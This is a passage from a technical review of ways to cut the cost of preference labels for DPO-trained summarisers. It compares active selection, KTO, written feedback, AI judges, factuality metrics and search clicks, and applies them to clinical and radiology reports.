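Singhal and colleagues tested D2PO mainly on toy tasks with a known scoring formula. In one, a small model had to use as many words as possible from a list. D2PO needed 100 new labels to reach the score that online DPO without a discriminator reached with 300. But both had started with 1,600 labels, so D2PO used 1,700 in total rather than 1,900, about a tenth fewer. The benefit was less clear on arithmetic problems.

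The D2PO study also used a general chat dataset, with a budget of 500 new labels from GPT-4. D2PO raised the scores GPT-4 gave to responses more than the alternatives did. On AlpacaEval 2, a separate chat benchmark, it won 8.3% of comparisons, compared with 6.4% for online DPO without a discriminator. When a reward model supplied the labels instead, D2PO won only 6.3%, while online DPO with a fixed reward model won 10.4%. The study reports no tests on summaries, but the method should suit them well if judging a summary is easier to learn than writing one.

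The discriminator should be separate from the policy. When Singhal and colleagues let the policy label its own outputs, training failed on two of the four toy tasks, probably because its labelling errors fed back into its judgement. *CoAct* (2026) proposes a similar loop, in which the model labels some pairs itself and sends selected ones to an outside labeller, so it carries the same risk.

The main lesson for a hospital is to keep part of its labelling budget for later, so that it can correct the reward model once the summaries have changed. Labels bought all at once cover only the starting model's summaries.

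### Ratings instead of comparisons

People can also judge one summary at a time. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues proposed in 2024, learns from single ratings of good or bad. Let r̂ again be a summary's implicit reward, and let z be an estimate of the KL divergence. Leaving out weights that balance the two kinds of rating, the loss is

L = 1 − σ(r̂ − βz) for a good summary, and
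L = 1 − σ(βz − r̂) for a bad one.

Training raises r̂ above the baseline βz for good summaries and lowers it below βz for bad ones. Unlike DPO, KTO needs a baseline, because each summary is rated without a second one to compare it with.

Rating one summary instead of comparing two saves less than a tenth of the reading, because a typical summary accounts for fewer than 30 of the 304 words in an average TL;DR comparison. The saving would be smaller still if the source were a long medical record.

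Ratings also depend on how strict each person is, since one doctor may accept most summaries and another may reject most. In a comparison, the same doctor applies the same standard to both summaries. KTO is most useful when ratings already exist, or when there is only one summary of each text. Its original tests used chat and reasoning tasks, not summarisation. A developer can turn existing pairs into ratings by treating the winner as good and the loser as bad, but the loser may also have been good.

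### Written summaries and comments

If no example summaries exist, some of the budget has to pay for writing them before DPO can begin. In *Loss-Based Active Learning for Neural Abstractive Summarization*, Ioannou, Passali and colleagues (2026) studied how to choose which texts to summarise when the budget allows only 150. Their method, LOBSTER, adds ten texts at a time. It finds the labelled examples that the model still predicts worst, narrows the unlabelled texts to a varied and representative group, and picks the texts in that group most similar to the difficult examples.

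The experiments covered email subject lines and two sets of news summaries, using two older summarisation models with five runs of each. LOBSTER was usually as good as the best alternative, but no selection rule was best in every test. It was also very fast. On one news dataset it chose a batch in 1.6 seconds, while a method that generates several summaries of every candidate text took nearly 18 minutes.

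The advantage of selection shrank as the budget grew. On the single-sentence news summaries, one model reached 90% of its full-data performance with 1,600 randomly chosen examples, fewer than any selection method needed. With 150 examples, some models were competitive with an untuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but they were scored with ROUGE and a similarity measure based on the same reference summaries. Both give higher scores to a model that has learned the dataset's style. The summaries came from existing datasets, so nobody measured how long the chosen texts would take to summarise. If a physician needed 20 minutes for each, 150 would take 50 hours, enough for 300 ten-minute judgements.

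Experts who judge a summary could also explain what is wrong with it. A comment such as "omits the penicillin allergy" gives a model much more information than a vote for the other summary. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) used written comments to train a reward model. They then trained the policy against it with reinforcement learning, collecting new comments as the policy changed. The tasks were writing short stories and planning research experiments.

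Training directly on the expert's scores for roughly 100,000 outputs served as the benchmark for the full possible improvement. For stories, fine-tuning the reward model on comments achieved about 80% of that improvement with up to 20 times fewer judgements, and all of it with three times fewer. For research plans, the same method achieved the full improvement with ten times fewer judgements. Putting the comments or a marking guide in the reward model's prompt took fewer resources but never achieved more than about 35%.

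The comments seem to have been essential. A reward model trained only on the expert's numerical scores failed within 200 steps of policy training, after which the stories got worse. Comments worked as well without scores as with them. Choosing which outputs to comment on made no difference in the prompt-based experiments, even when Ye and Benton picked the ones where the reward model and the expert disagreed most.

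Even with these savings, expert comments would be expensive. The cheapest fine-tuning run for stories began with 3,000 comments and added 1,500 at each update. If a physician spent ten minutes on each, the first 3,000 would take 500 hours and cost between $62,500 and $100,000. The expert in these experiments was a larger language model from Anthropic's Claude family, which wrote long comments without tiring. Busy clinicians would write shorter ones. Ye and Benton also ran each method only once or twice.

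| Method | Task for the annotator | Source of labels in the tests | Tested on summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap and entropy rules (Muldrew and colleagues) | Compare selected pairs | GPT-4 | Yes, TL;DR |
| ActiveDPO (Lin and colleagues) | Compare selected pairs | Reward model trained on human labels | Yes, TL;DR |
| D2PO (Singhal and colleagues) | Compare a few new pairs at intervals | Scoring formulas, GPT-4 and a reward model | No |
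| KTO | Rate single summaries | Existing preference data | Not in its original tests |
| LOBSTER (Ioannou and colleagues) | Write summaries of selected texts | Existing summaries | Yes, emails and news |
| Written feedback (Ye and Benton) | Comment on outputs | Claude models | No |

None of these experiments paid people to do the labelling that its method would require. This matters most for rules that select difficult cases, because people take longest and disagree most on those. Halving the number of labels would save nothing if each selected pair took twice as long to judge.

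## Replacing human labels with AI judges, metrics and clicks

Many experiments on small labelling budgets used a model in place of a human annotator. In practice, developers can likewise train a summariser with DPO without paying people to compare summaries, by taking labels from a language model, automatic measures of factual accuracy or search engine users' clicks. These labels cost far less than human ones, but labels from each source contain systematic errors that DPO can amplify.

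| Source of labels | What goes in | How the pair is made | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI judge | Texts, two summaries of each, written instructions | The judge picks the better summary | The judge favours long summaries or one position in the prompt |
| Decoding contrast | Texts only | A cautious way of generating text supplies the winner and a random one the loser | The "winner" is sometimes the worse summary |
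| Factuality metrics | Texts only | The model writes two summaries and the metrics pick one | Summaries lose useful detail |
| Clicks | Live traffic | Users click one summary more often than the other | Tempting summaries beat informative ones |

### The first AI labels for TL;DR

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) follows the same stages as RLHF, but an AI judge supplies the labels. *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, the Google study behind the estimate of $0.67 for a human TL;DR comparison, tested it in 2023. The researchers kept the posts and summaries from OpenAI's dataset and replaced the human choices with those of PaLM 2 L, then a large Google model. Labelling a pair took three steps:

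1. The judge receives a definition of a good summary, the post and both summaries, and writes out its reasoning.
2. With that reasoning added to the prompt, the judge answers "1" or "2", and the researchers record the probability of each answer.
3. They repeat the process with the summaries in the opposite order and average the probabilities.

Averaging the judge's probabilities over both orders gives a graded label. If the judge gives summary A a probability of 0.9 when A comes first and 0.4 when it comes second, the label for A is 0.65. In DPO, this label would have a finite ideal margin of log(0.65/0.35), or 0.62, whereas a single human choice has no finite ideal margin. The graded label helps only if the judge's confidence reflects how divided people would be.

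The study used reinforcement learning, not DPO. It trained one reward model on the AI labels and another on the human labels, used each to train a much smaller PaLM 2 model, and had people rank the summaries.

| Comparison | Win rate | Win rate corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| AI labels against the SFT model | 71% | 59% |
| Human labels against the SFT model | 73% | 61% |
| AI labels against human labels | 50% | 47% |

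The researchers estimated that AI labelling was more than ten times cheaper than human labelling. Human labels at $0.67 a comparison would cost about $62,000 for the 92,858 training pairs in the public TL;DR release, while AI labels would cost less than $6,200. Adding AI labels to the human ones did not improve on human labels alone.

The judge matched human labels 78% of the time, which the study compares with 73% to 77% agreement among people. This comparison favours the judge, because the 78% covers only pairs on which the human labeller was highly confident, and people would presumably agree more often on those pairs too.

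Smaller judges were much worse. PaLM 2 XS matched the human labels 63% of the time, and in 56% of pairs it chose the same position after the researchers swapped the summaries, compared with 50% expected from random guessing. Even so, people preferred a policy trained on its labels to the SFT model 68% of the time, perhaps because averaging the two orders cancels much of the position bias.

### Fresh labels at every step

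*Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) replaces the reward model with an AI judge that labels summaries during training. At each step, the policy generates two summaries of a post, the judge compares them in both orders, and the DPO loss updates the policy. Online DPO with a reward model differs because the reward model is trained on human labels.

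Guo and colleagues found that the method takes about 2,000 steps, or 256,000 labelled comparisons, to visibly change a model's behaviour. At $0.67 each, human labels for those comparisons would cost more than $170,000.

Three human raters compared the best online policy on TL;DR with the best offline DPO policy, which was trained on OpenAI's human labels. They preferred the online policy's summary 63.7% of the time and the offline policy's 7.7%, and the rest were ties. These percentages match 58 wins, 7 losses and 26 ties on 91 posts, so the test was probably small, but a gap that large is very unlikely to be chance. IPO and SLiC gained at least as much from online labels as DPO did. In a comparison of four policies, raters chose online DPO 58% of the time, offline DPO 7%, RLHF 6% and RLAIF 3%, with 26% ties.

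RLAIF did badly here even though its labels came from the same judge. Guo and colleagues suggest that its reward model became unreliable as the policy's summaries changed. To test this, they used the reward model to label the pairs for online DPO. Gemini Pro, an automatic evaluator, preferred the resulting policy to one trained on the judge's own labels less than 30% of the time. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* found something similar with PaLM 2 XS as the judge. People preferred summaries from a policy trained on the judge's direct scores 60% of the time over those from a policy trained with a reward model fitted to the judge's labels, or 56% after correcting for length.

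The advantage over human labels depends on a strong judge. The table shows online DPO's win rates on TL;DR, as assessed by Gemini Pro, with judges of three sizes. The policy is the same size as the smallest judge.

| Judge | Against the SFT model | Against offline DPO | Against RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 XS | 82% | 36% | 50% |
| PaLM 2 S | 87% | 47% | 64% |
| PaLM 2 L | 95% | 82% | 87% |

With either of the smaller judges, offline DPO on existing human labels was the better choice.

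Online DPO also produced much longer summaries than the other methods. Raters still scored them higher when Guo and colleagues compared summaries of similar length, so length doesn't fully explain its lead. A developer can change the standard the judge applies by editing its instructions, without relabelling anything. In a chat experiment, telling the judge to favour very short answers reduced the average answer from about 120 tokens to 40, but raters' quality scores fell from 4.08 to 3.26 out of 5.

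### How well newer judges match people

*Direct Advantage Regression* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) measured how often ten judges agreed with the human labels on 1,000 TL;DR pairs. Each judge compared the summaries directly and also scored each one separately.

| Judge | Comparing both summaries | Scoring each separately |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 65% | 70% |
| Llama-3-70B | 58% | 74% |
| GPT-4 | 73% | 76% |
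| Llama-3.1-405B | 73% | 79% |

All ten judges agreed with people more often when they scored each summary separately than when they compared two directly. Position bias probably explains part of the difference. The figures for direct comparison average over both orders, so a judge that always picked the first summary would get 50%. The best result is higher than the 72% agreement between two of OpenAI's labellers, which is possible because a judge that chooses like a typical labeller avoids some of the quirks of individuals.

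Newer judges still have strong biases when two summaries are close in quality. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models summarise 200 recent Guardian science articles and four judges compare the results. The longer summary won 74% of the time, although the winner was on average only 13 or 14 words longer than the loser. After the models rewrote their summaries until nearly all were within 10% of a target length, the longer summary's share of wins fell to 57%.

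With length controlled, the position of the summaries affected verdicts most. When the judges had to name a winner, swapping the summaries reversed between 24% and 53% of verdicts, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. Most judges favoured whichever summary was next to the article. Letting them declare a tie and asking them to reflect on each criterion first reduced disagreement between the two orders by 44% to 65%. The study measured only consistency, so it doesn't establish that the remaining verdicts match people's.

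Length bias is more dangerous for DPO than position bias. A developer can detect position bias by swapping the order of the summaries, then drop the pairs on which the verdict changes. Swapping doesn't reveal length bias, because a judge that favours the longer summary will choose it in either order. Human labellers' mild preference for length was enough to make DPO's summaries twice as long as those in the TL;DR data, and a judge with a stronger preference could make them even longer.

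Judges also tend to favour text written by models. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) collected more than 94,000 AI judgements comparing human and model summaries. For all but one judge, the fewer words the two summaries shared, the more often the judge chose the model's. The preference extended even to summaries by small models. This preference is a particular problem when a developer asks a judge to choose between a human-written reference and a model's summary.

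*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) reports a result more favourable to AI judges. Crowd workers and five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, ranked human and model summaries from five datasets. The study excluded each model's verdicts on its own summaries. Crowd workers preferred the human summaries in 66% to 90% of comparisons with each model, and the AI judges did so in 70% to 95%. Both groups rated the human summaries higher for information and accuracy, while the model summaries did better on fluency. The two groups agreed about whole systems, which does not show that they agreed on individual pairs, but the result suggests that AI judges do better when they rate each quality separately and do not judge their own summaries.

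### Labels for separate qualities

Scoring summaries on separate qualities also leads to better training pairs. In *Learning to Summarize from LLM-generated Feedback*, Song, Yun and colleagues (2024) collected 13 models' summaries of texts from seven domains, such as news, medical papers and meetings. They labelled the summaries in four ways and built 92,000 pairs from each set of labels. The preferred summary in each pair had to score at least 4 out of 5 or 80%, depending on the scale, and the rejected one had to score at least one point or 20 percentage points lower.

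The most detailed labels came from Llama-3-70B, which checked each sentence against the source and looked for each key fact in the summary. Song and colleagues cite a project that paid more than $30,000 for human labels of this kind on 2,025 summaries, or about $15 per summary.

Llama-3-8B was trained with DPO on each set of pairs. Crowd workers then checked 70 summaries from each model, with three workers on each task.

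| Model and labels | Faithful sentences | Key facts covered | Sentences that convey a key fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, no DPO | 90.2% | 63.6% | 78.4% |
| DPO, one overall score from Llama-3-8B | 86.8% | 66.9% | 82.6% |
| DPO, one overall score from Llama-3-70B | 94.7% | 67.5% | 84.0% |
| DPO, three scores from Llama-3-70B | 92.5% | 66.4% | 86.9% |
| DPO, sentence and fact checks by Llama-3-70B | 98.0% | 69.7% | 95.9% |
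| Llama-3-70B, no DPO | 95.3% | 65.9% | 79.2% |

Asking for three scores instead of one made little difference, but detailed checks helped a lot. With three coarse scores, 81% of the rejected summaries came from older models such as BART, so the pairs mainly taught the policy to write like a modern language model. Detailed checks cut that share to 31%, so more of the pairs contrasted good and bad summaries by modern models.

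Training on one quality alone made others worse. When the labels rewarded only conciseness, the share of sentences conveying a key fact rose from 45% to 89%, but the share of key facts covered fell from 58% to 49%, as measured by an automatic evaluator.

Song and colleagues also compared AI labels with human ones. About 1,000 pairs with human labels raised the average automatic score from 63.2% to 66.6%, and 5,000 pairs with AI labels raised it to 70.2%. This doesn't show which kind of label is more useful, because the numbers of pairs differ. The AI labels also probably had an advantage because the evaluator used the same checking method.

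A strong judge could write summaries instead of labelling them. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) tested this on general instructions in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*. Supervised training on GPT-4's answers matched or beat the usual supervised training on GPT-3.5's answers followed by DPO on GPT-4's labels. For summaries, Song and colleagues found DPO clearly better than supervised training on the best of the 13 models' summaries, but those summaries mostly came from models other than the judge. Having a strong judge write training examples is therefore worth trying before building a labelling system.

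### Pairs from decoding methods and factuality metrics

*Model-based Preference Optimization in Abstractive Summarization without Human Feedback* (2024) uses no judge. Its method, MPO, relies on the fact that a model's accuracy depends on how it chooses each word. Beam search keeps several promising partial summaries at each step, then returns the most probable summary it has found. Random sampling draws each word by chance and makes more factual errors. MPO always labels the beam-search summary as preferred and the random one as rejected, then trains on the pairs with DPO.

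That rule is right on average but wrong for some pairs. Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2025), in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, instead score both summaries. They use two metrics:

- SBERTScore finds the source sentence closest in meaning to each summary sentence and averages the similarities.
- SummaC estimates whether sentences in the source logically support each sentence in the summary.

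The two metrics use different scales, so Ye and colleagues recorded only which summary each metric ranked higher. They kept a pair only if both metrics ranked the same summary higher, and this filter removed 27% to 37% of pairs.

They also make the two summaries as similar as possible by taking the two best results of beam search, or pairing the best one with the output of greedy decoding, which picks the most probable word at each step. If the summaries differ only in whether the poster's mother "left" or "died", the label concerns a single fact, whereas two very different summaries would also teach the model about style and length.

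The experiments used TL;DR and XSum, a set of news articles with one-sentence summaries. AlignScore, a third automatic metric, measured factual consistency. The table shows the TL;DR results. The last column gives the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o mini judged the new summaries better overall than the starting model's.

| Model | Before training | RLHF on human labels | MPO | Two metrics | Win rate against starting model |
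|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART-large | 84.9 | 73.1 | 88.1 | 94.2 | 47% |
| GPT-J | 89.6 | 81.5 | 92.3 | 93.8 | 47% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 91.4 | 90.2 | 86.4 | 93.5 | 43% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (7B distilled) | 89.1 | – | 89.7 | 90.9 | 41% |

The largest gain was on XSum, where BART-large, which predates the era of large language models, went from 61.9 to 86.6. Newer models had less room to improve. Removing pairs on which the metrics disagreed raised AlignScore in 11 of 16 settings and lowered it in the other five, all of which used the two older models.

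Overall quality seems to have suffered slightly. ROUGE-L fell in every experiment, and GPT-4o mini usually preferred the starting model's summaries. It also preferred summaries from models trained with RLHF about 60% of the time. Its explanations mostly cited their greater detail. Ye and colleagues point out that leaving out detail reduces the risk of an error. Similarly, DPO on factual accuracy made answers to general questions shorter.

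No person checked these summaries. AlignScore works on the same principle as SummaC, so the two may miss the same errors. Copying also raises scores on these metrics, since a sentence taken word for word from the post gets a perfect SBERTScore. The human checks in Song and colleagues' study are therefore stronger evidence of better summaries than the gains in AlignScore are.

### Clicks from a search engine

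Companies with many users can collect preferences without asking for them. *Leveraging Generative Models for Real-Time Query-Driven Text Summarization* (Xiong, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system at Baidu, the Chinese search company. The system shows a short extract from each web page, chosen to suit the user's query. Because it has to produce the extract in a fraction of a second, its model has only 0.1 billion parameters.

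The researchers picked common combinations of query and page and generated several summaries of each with different decoding settings. They then tested two of these summaries live in the same position on the results page. If users clearly and consistently clicked one more often, it became the preferred summary in a DPO pair. Keeping the position fixed matters because people click higher results more often, regardless of the text.

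Click-based DPO raised ROUGE-2, which counts shared word pairs, from 45.9 to 51.3 when measured against summaries written by professional annotators. Clicks therefore seem to carry some information about what annotators consider a good summary. However, these are recall scores, which longer summaries can raise, so part of the gain could come from length.

Annotators also compared the finished system with Baidu's existing one. The new system's win rate was 20.7 percentage points higher than its loss rate, and it was about level with a model 100 times larger. In a live test against the old system, the click-through rate rose by 0.81% and the rate at which users found satisfactory results rose by 0.62%. These tests cover the whole system, which was also trained on a larger model's summaries and on human-written ones, so they don't isolate the contribution of clicks.

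A click mostly indicates that a summary made someone want to read the page. A summary that fully answers the question may get fewer clicks than one that breaks off just before the answer, and users can't judge a summary's accuracy before seeing the source. Xiong and colleagues reduce these problems by having the model extract text from the page instead of rewriting it, and by periodically repeating supervised training. The small rise in satisfaction also suggests that the new summaries don't merely attract clicks. But the method needs heavy traffic on the same pages, so it is useless for a hospital whose records each have a handful of readers.

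### Whether the errors carry over

One objection to AI labels is that the student learns the judge's mistakes and a similar judge then rewards it for them. Some published results can't settle this because they don't show whether readers would agree with the AI scores. In one of He and colleagues' experiments, a method that picked the best of several summaries by an AI score won 98% of comparisons with the reference summaries, as judged by GPT-4 Turbo. Its summaries averaged 409 characters, compared with 160 for offline DPO. *Beyond Overlap Metrics* (Mei, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) used a reward built with GPT-4 to train a model to summarise conversations, and a 72-billion-parameter reward model instead of people to measure preference.

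Where researchers also used human raters, the raters confirmed most of the improvement. They gave Guo and colleagues' online policy a 78% win rate against offline DPO, counting ties as half a win, which was close to the 82% from Gemini Pro. In Song and colleagues' study, detailed AI labels raised the average of the three quality measures by 10.5 percentage points according to people and 10.3 according to the automatic evaluator, even though that evaluator closely resembled the labeller.

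The same studies show that a judge's errors pass to the model trained on its labels. When the weak Llama-3-8B judge supplied the labels, the trained model produced a smaller share of faithful sentences than the untrained model. The human evaluation covered only 70 summaries per model, so its result could be due to chance, but the automatic evaluation showed a similar drop on 1,400 texts.

Human evaluation doesn't catch every inherited error, because people share some of the judge's biases. Human raters preferred RLAIF's summaries to the SFT model's 71% of the time, but correcting for length cut that to 59%. Human preferences are also an unreliable standard of accuracy. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, RLHF on human TL;DR labels lowered AlignScore for all three models tested. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* describes cases in which the policy trained on human labels invented details, such as the poster's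 age, and the policy trained on AI labels did not, though a blind comparison of 70 posts found no significant difference in accuracy. To find errors like these, a developer has to ask people to check the facts in summaries of matched length against the source, as well as to say which summary they prefer.

### The human labels that remain

None of these methods removed human work entirely. The TL;DR policies started from a model trained on summaries that Reddit users had written. Baidu's system used 6,160 human-annotated examples for supervised training and another 1,000 to prepare its larger teacher model.

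Developers also need human comparisons to choose a judge and its instructions. Giving PaLM 2 L eight worked examples, for instance, reduced its agreement with people from 77% to 70%. A judge that performs well on Reddit posts may not perform well on specialist texts. Zarei and colleagues cite a study in which AI judges matched experts only about two thirds of the time on tasks that required expert knowledge. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* recommends keeping trained human experts as the standard in medicine and law.

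Testing an AI judge takes far fewer labels than training a model. With 300 pairs, the margin of error on an agreement rate of 75% is about five points. At the earlier estimate of $21 to $33 per physician's judgement, those pairs would cost $6,300 to $9,900, compared with at least $1.4 million for a dataset as large as OpenAI's. Having a second physician judge every pair would double the cost but would also show how often physicians agree with each other. Without that figure, a developer can't tell whether 75% agreement means that the AI judge is poor or that physicians often disagree themselves.

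## Medical summaries and languages with little data

Physicians' judgements are so expensive that researchers who apply DPO to medical text have rarely bought any for training. Most build their preference pairs from existing documents, other models' output or automatic checks. What the model learns then depends on how the two texts in each pair differ, and they often don't differ in the way the developer cares about.

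### A strong model's summaries against a weak one's

Savage, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine*, made preference pairs for summarisation without human judgement. They used 5,250 synthetic hospital discharge notes, each to be summarised in two or three sentences for a physician. For each note, the preferred summary came from GPT-4 and the rejected one from Llama-2-7B, a much weaker model. They trained two open models on 4,500 of these notes, first with SFT on GPT-4's summaries and then with DPO on the pairs. GPT-4 rated the models' summaries of 300 other notes on a scale from 1 to 5.

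| Model | Before training | After SFT | After SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 4.11 | 4.21 | 4.34 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.93 | 3.98 | 4.08 |

The gains from DPO were statistically significant but small, and no clinician checked them. GPT-4 both wrote the preferred summaries and rated the final ones, so scores may have risen partly because the models learned to write like GPT-4. On the other tasks, DPO did better than SFT at answering medical exam questions and at choosing who should reply to a patient's message. It had mixed results at judging a message's urgency, and it did not improve on SFT at recognising urinary tract infections, where SFT was already nearly perfect.

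A thousand steps of DPO on the summaries took 160 minutes on one GPU, compared with 50 minutes for SFT. At $3 per GPU-hour, the DPO run would cost $8, less than the estimated cost of one judgement from a physician.

### Pairs from a claim checker

VERI-DPO, a method that Liu, Ni and colleagues (2026) describe in *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation*, pairs summaries that differ mainly in accuracy. The task is to write the "brief hospital course", the part of a discharge summary that explains what happened during a patient's stay. The researchers first trained a medical model with eight billion parameters to check single claims against the patient's record. It learned from 9,217 claims that clinicians had labelled as supported by the record, contradicted by it or not addressed in it. They then mined the pairs in four steps:

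1. Draw 30 selections of evidence from each of 72 patients' records, and have Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write eight summaries of each selection.
2. Split every summary into claims, find the relevant passages in the record and have the checker label each claim.
3. Give each summary a score based on its labels.
4. Keep a better and a worse summary of the same selection if they pass a set of filters.

The 2,160 selections yielded 1,513 pairs. For a summary with n claims, of which s are supported, c contradicted and u not addressed, the score is

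U = s − 3c − 0.5u + 0.25 min(n, 12),

minus penalties for repetition and for stock phrases about the summary itself. The two scores in a pair must differ by at least 2, and the numbers of claims by no more than six. The preferred summary may contain at most two claims that the checker labels as contradicted, and the rejected one must contain at least one that the checker flags with a wide margin.

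These rules stop the model from gaining accuracy by saying less. Suppose that the model writes three summaries of one selection:

| Summary | Supported | Contradicted | Not addressed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 13 | 1 | 0 | 13 |
| B | 9 | 5 | 1 | −3.5 |
| C | 6 | 0 | 0 | 7.5 |

C is the only summary without an error, but A scores higher because it contains more than twice as many supported claims. C can't be paired with B either, since their claim counts differ by nine. The remaining pair, with A preferred to B, compares two summaries of similar size. Liu and colleagues also rejected any trained version whose summaries, on average, were more than 5% shorter than the original model's or contained over half a claim fewer.

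The checker is unreliable on single claims: when it flagged one by a wide margin, clinicians' labels confirmed the contradiction only 29% of the time, though this is well above the 8% rate among all claims. The checker's labels are more useful when added up over a whole summary, because random errors partly cancel out. The preferred summaries averaged 0.5 flagged claims and the rejected ones 4.8.

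Liu and colleagues compared DPO with two simpler uses of the same checker. One was SFT on the preferred summaries alone. The other was to generate eight summaries each time with the original model and use the checker to pick the best. They tested the methods on 120 selections from 20 other patients, with GPT-4o as a second judge.

| Method | Contradicted claims, own checker | Contradicted claims, GPT-4o | Supported claims per summary, GPT-4o | Length in characters |
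|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10.7% | 11.6% | 12.0 | 1,855 |
| SFT on preferred summaries | 10.1% | 10.0% | 12.8 | 1,865 |
| Best of eight | 3.4% | 8.3% | 14.4 | 1,900 |
| VERI-DPO | 1.9% | 6.4% | 14.6 | 2,159 |

SFT on the preferred summaries barely helped, as Rafailov and colleagues had found on TL;DR. Picking the best of eight summaries worked much better, but it requires generating and checking all eight for every patient, while the DPO model writes one. DPO's lead over best-of-eight may partly reflect the selection rule, which penalised a contradicted claim about a third as heavily as the mining score did. GPT-4o's figures measure DPO's benefit more fairly, because the DPO model was trained on the other checker's preferences. By GPT-4o's figures, DPO cut the rate of contradicted claims by 45%, and its summaries were longer and contained more supported claims.

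Two researchers who specialise in clinical text, but are not practising clinicians, compared 50 pairs of summaries without knowing which model had written each one. In their 100 judgements of accuracy, they preferred VERI-DPO 56 times and the original model 18 times. They also preferred VERI-DPO for keeping important information, by 47 to 20.

The gain came from the choice of pairs. DPO on randomly chosen and randomly labelled pairs left the rate of contradicted claims, as measured by GPT-4o, at 10.2%, compared with 7.4% for the full method in the same experiment. Without the controls on coverage and repetition, the rate was 8.6% and the summaries contained five times as much repetition.

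On a newer dataset of 1,000 patients from the same hospital, the benefit was smaller. GPT-4o's rate fell only from 11.2% to 10.2%, and 54% of VERI-DPO's summaries still contained at least one contradicted claim.

The method needs no human comparisons of summaries, but it still relies on claims labelled by clinicians. Having one clinician label the 9,217 claims at one a minute would cost $19,000 to $31,000 at the hourly rates given earlier, and the dataset used majority votes, which would multiply that cost. Having physicians judge the 1,513 pairs directly would cost $32,000 to $50,000. A hospital that had to label its own claims might save little at first, though it could reuse the checker on any number of new summaries.

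### Accuracy or wording

Hospitals already have many reports written by clinicians, which could provide cheaper preference pairs, with the clinician's report as the preferred text and the model's own faulty draft as the rejected one. Most tests of this idea involve radiology or ultrasound reports. Writing a report from an image isn't summarisation, but the pairs raise the same difficulty in both tasks. A clinician's report differs from a draft in phrasing, order and length as well as in facts, and the DPO loss doesn't separate these differences.

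Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistically-Aligned and Visually-Grounded Preference Optimization for Clinically-Augmented Medical Report Generation*, measured how much this matters for chest X-rays. Their method, DPO-Clin, compares the findings in the model's draft with those in the radiologist's report. GPT-4o then rewrites the draft to match the radiologist's facts while keeping the draft's wording, and this version becomes the preferred text. The base model, RADAR, was already an advanced report generator. An automatic classifier checked which of 14 conditions each report mentioned and scored its agreement with the radiologist's report as an F1 score, where 100% is perfect.

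RADAR scored 62.7%. DPO-Clin raised this to 65.4%, but the score reached only about 64% when the researchers used the radiologists' original reports as the preferred texts. Word-overlap scores were slightly higher with the original reports. Training on pairs that differ in wording as well as facts therefore still improved accuracy, but by half or less of DPO-Clin's gain. No clinician judged the outputs. The method also trains on pairs of images, so the figures may not carry over to summaries of text.

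Rewriting can also make results worse. In a simpler version of the method that did not use the comparison of findings to guide GPT-4o, the F1 score fell to 61.5%, below that of the untrained model.

Style matters less when the model has already learned it. In *UltraReporter for transforming spoken diagnostic cues into structured ultrasound reports*, Hao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to expand a doctor's brief remarks during a scan, such as "liver cyst, 1.2 by 1.1", into a full report in Chinese. They first ran SFT with the hospital's own templates. A language model then picked out inaccurate or incomplete drafts, and the researchers paired 1,804 of them with the original reports. A typical faulty draft gave the gallbladder's measurements as the size of the gallstones.

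GPT-4.1 rated the reports on 1,311 real examinations. DPO raised accuracy from 4.62 to 4.82 out of 5 and completeness from 4.78 to 4.82, while structure, clarity and conciseness hardly changed. This suggests the model mostly learned accuracy from these pairs. Three specialists also compared 50 of the system's reports with the doctors' own, without knowing which was which. They judged 36 pairs equal, preferred the system's report in six and the doctor's in eight.

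In *Random Direct Preference Optimization for Radiography Report Generation* (2025), one radiologist reviewed 100 chest X-ray cases and also favoured DPO, preferring the DPO model's report in 33 cases, the original model's in seven and neither in the other 60. A lead that large is unlikely to be chance, but it reflects only one reader's preferences.

Imitating clinicians' text can also cause errors, because clinicians know things that the source text leaves out. Radiologists often compare an X-ray with an earlier one, so a model trained on their reports may invent such comparisons. *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation* (2024) used DPO to target only this fault. According to a review by Vahdati, Mahmoudi and colleagues, *Decoding large language models for radiology* (2025), the aim was to remove the invented comparisons while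 keeping the reports clinically accurate.

In *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026) found the same problem with summaries for patients leaving hospital. Clinicians counted 29 unsupported or false statements in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's summaries. After SFT on clinician-written summaries, the count rose to 57. The clinicians who wrote those summaries could draw on more than the notes given to the model, so the model probably learned to add details without a source. DPO could reinforce this behaviour if such summaries are the preferred responses in its training pairs.

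The researchers instead built both summaries in each pair from the model's own writing. A tool called MedCAT linked the medical terms in a draft to those in the source and flagged the ones without support. The model then revised its draft, and the revision became the preferred summary. Training on these pairs with DPO cut the number of errors from 29 to 15. Unsupported statements fell from 21 to 7, but statements that contradicted the source stayed at 8.

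DPO can lower the loss without making a model much more accurate. *MedLLM* (2026) trained a medical question-answering model with only 0.1 billion parameters and found that DPO sharply widened the margin between right and wrong answers but barely changed how many questions the model answered correctly.

### Arabic, Norwegian and Ukrainian

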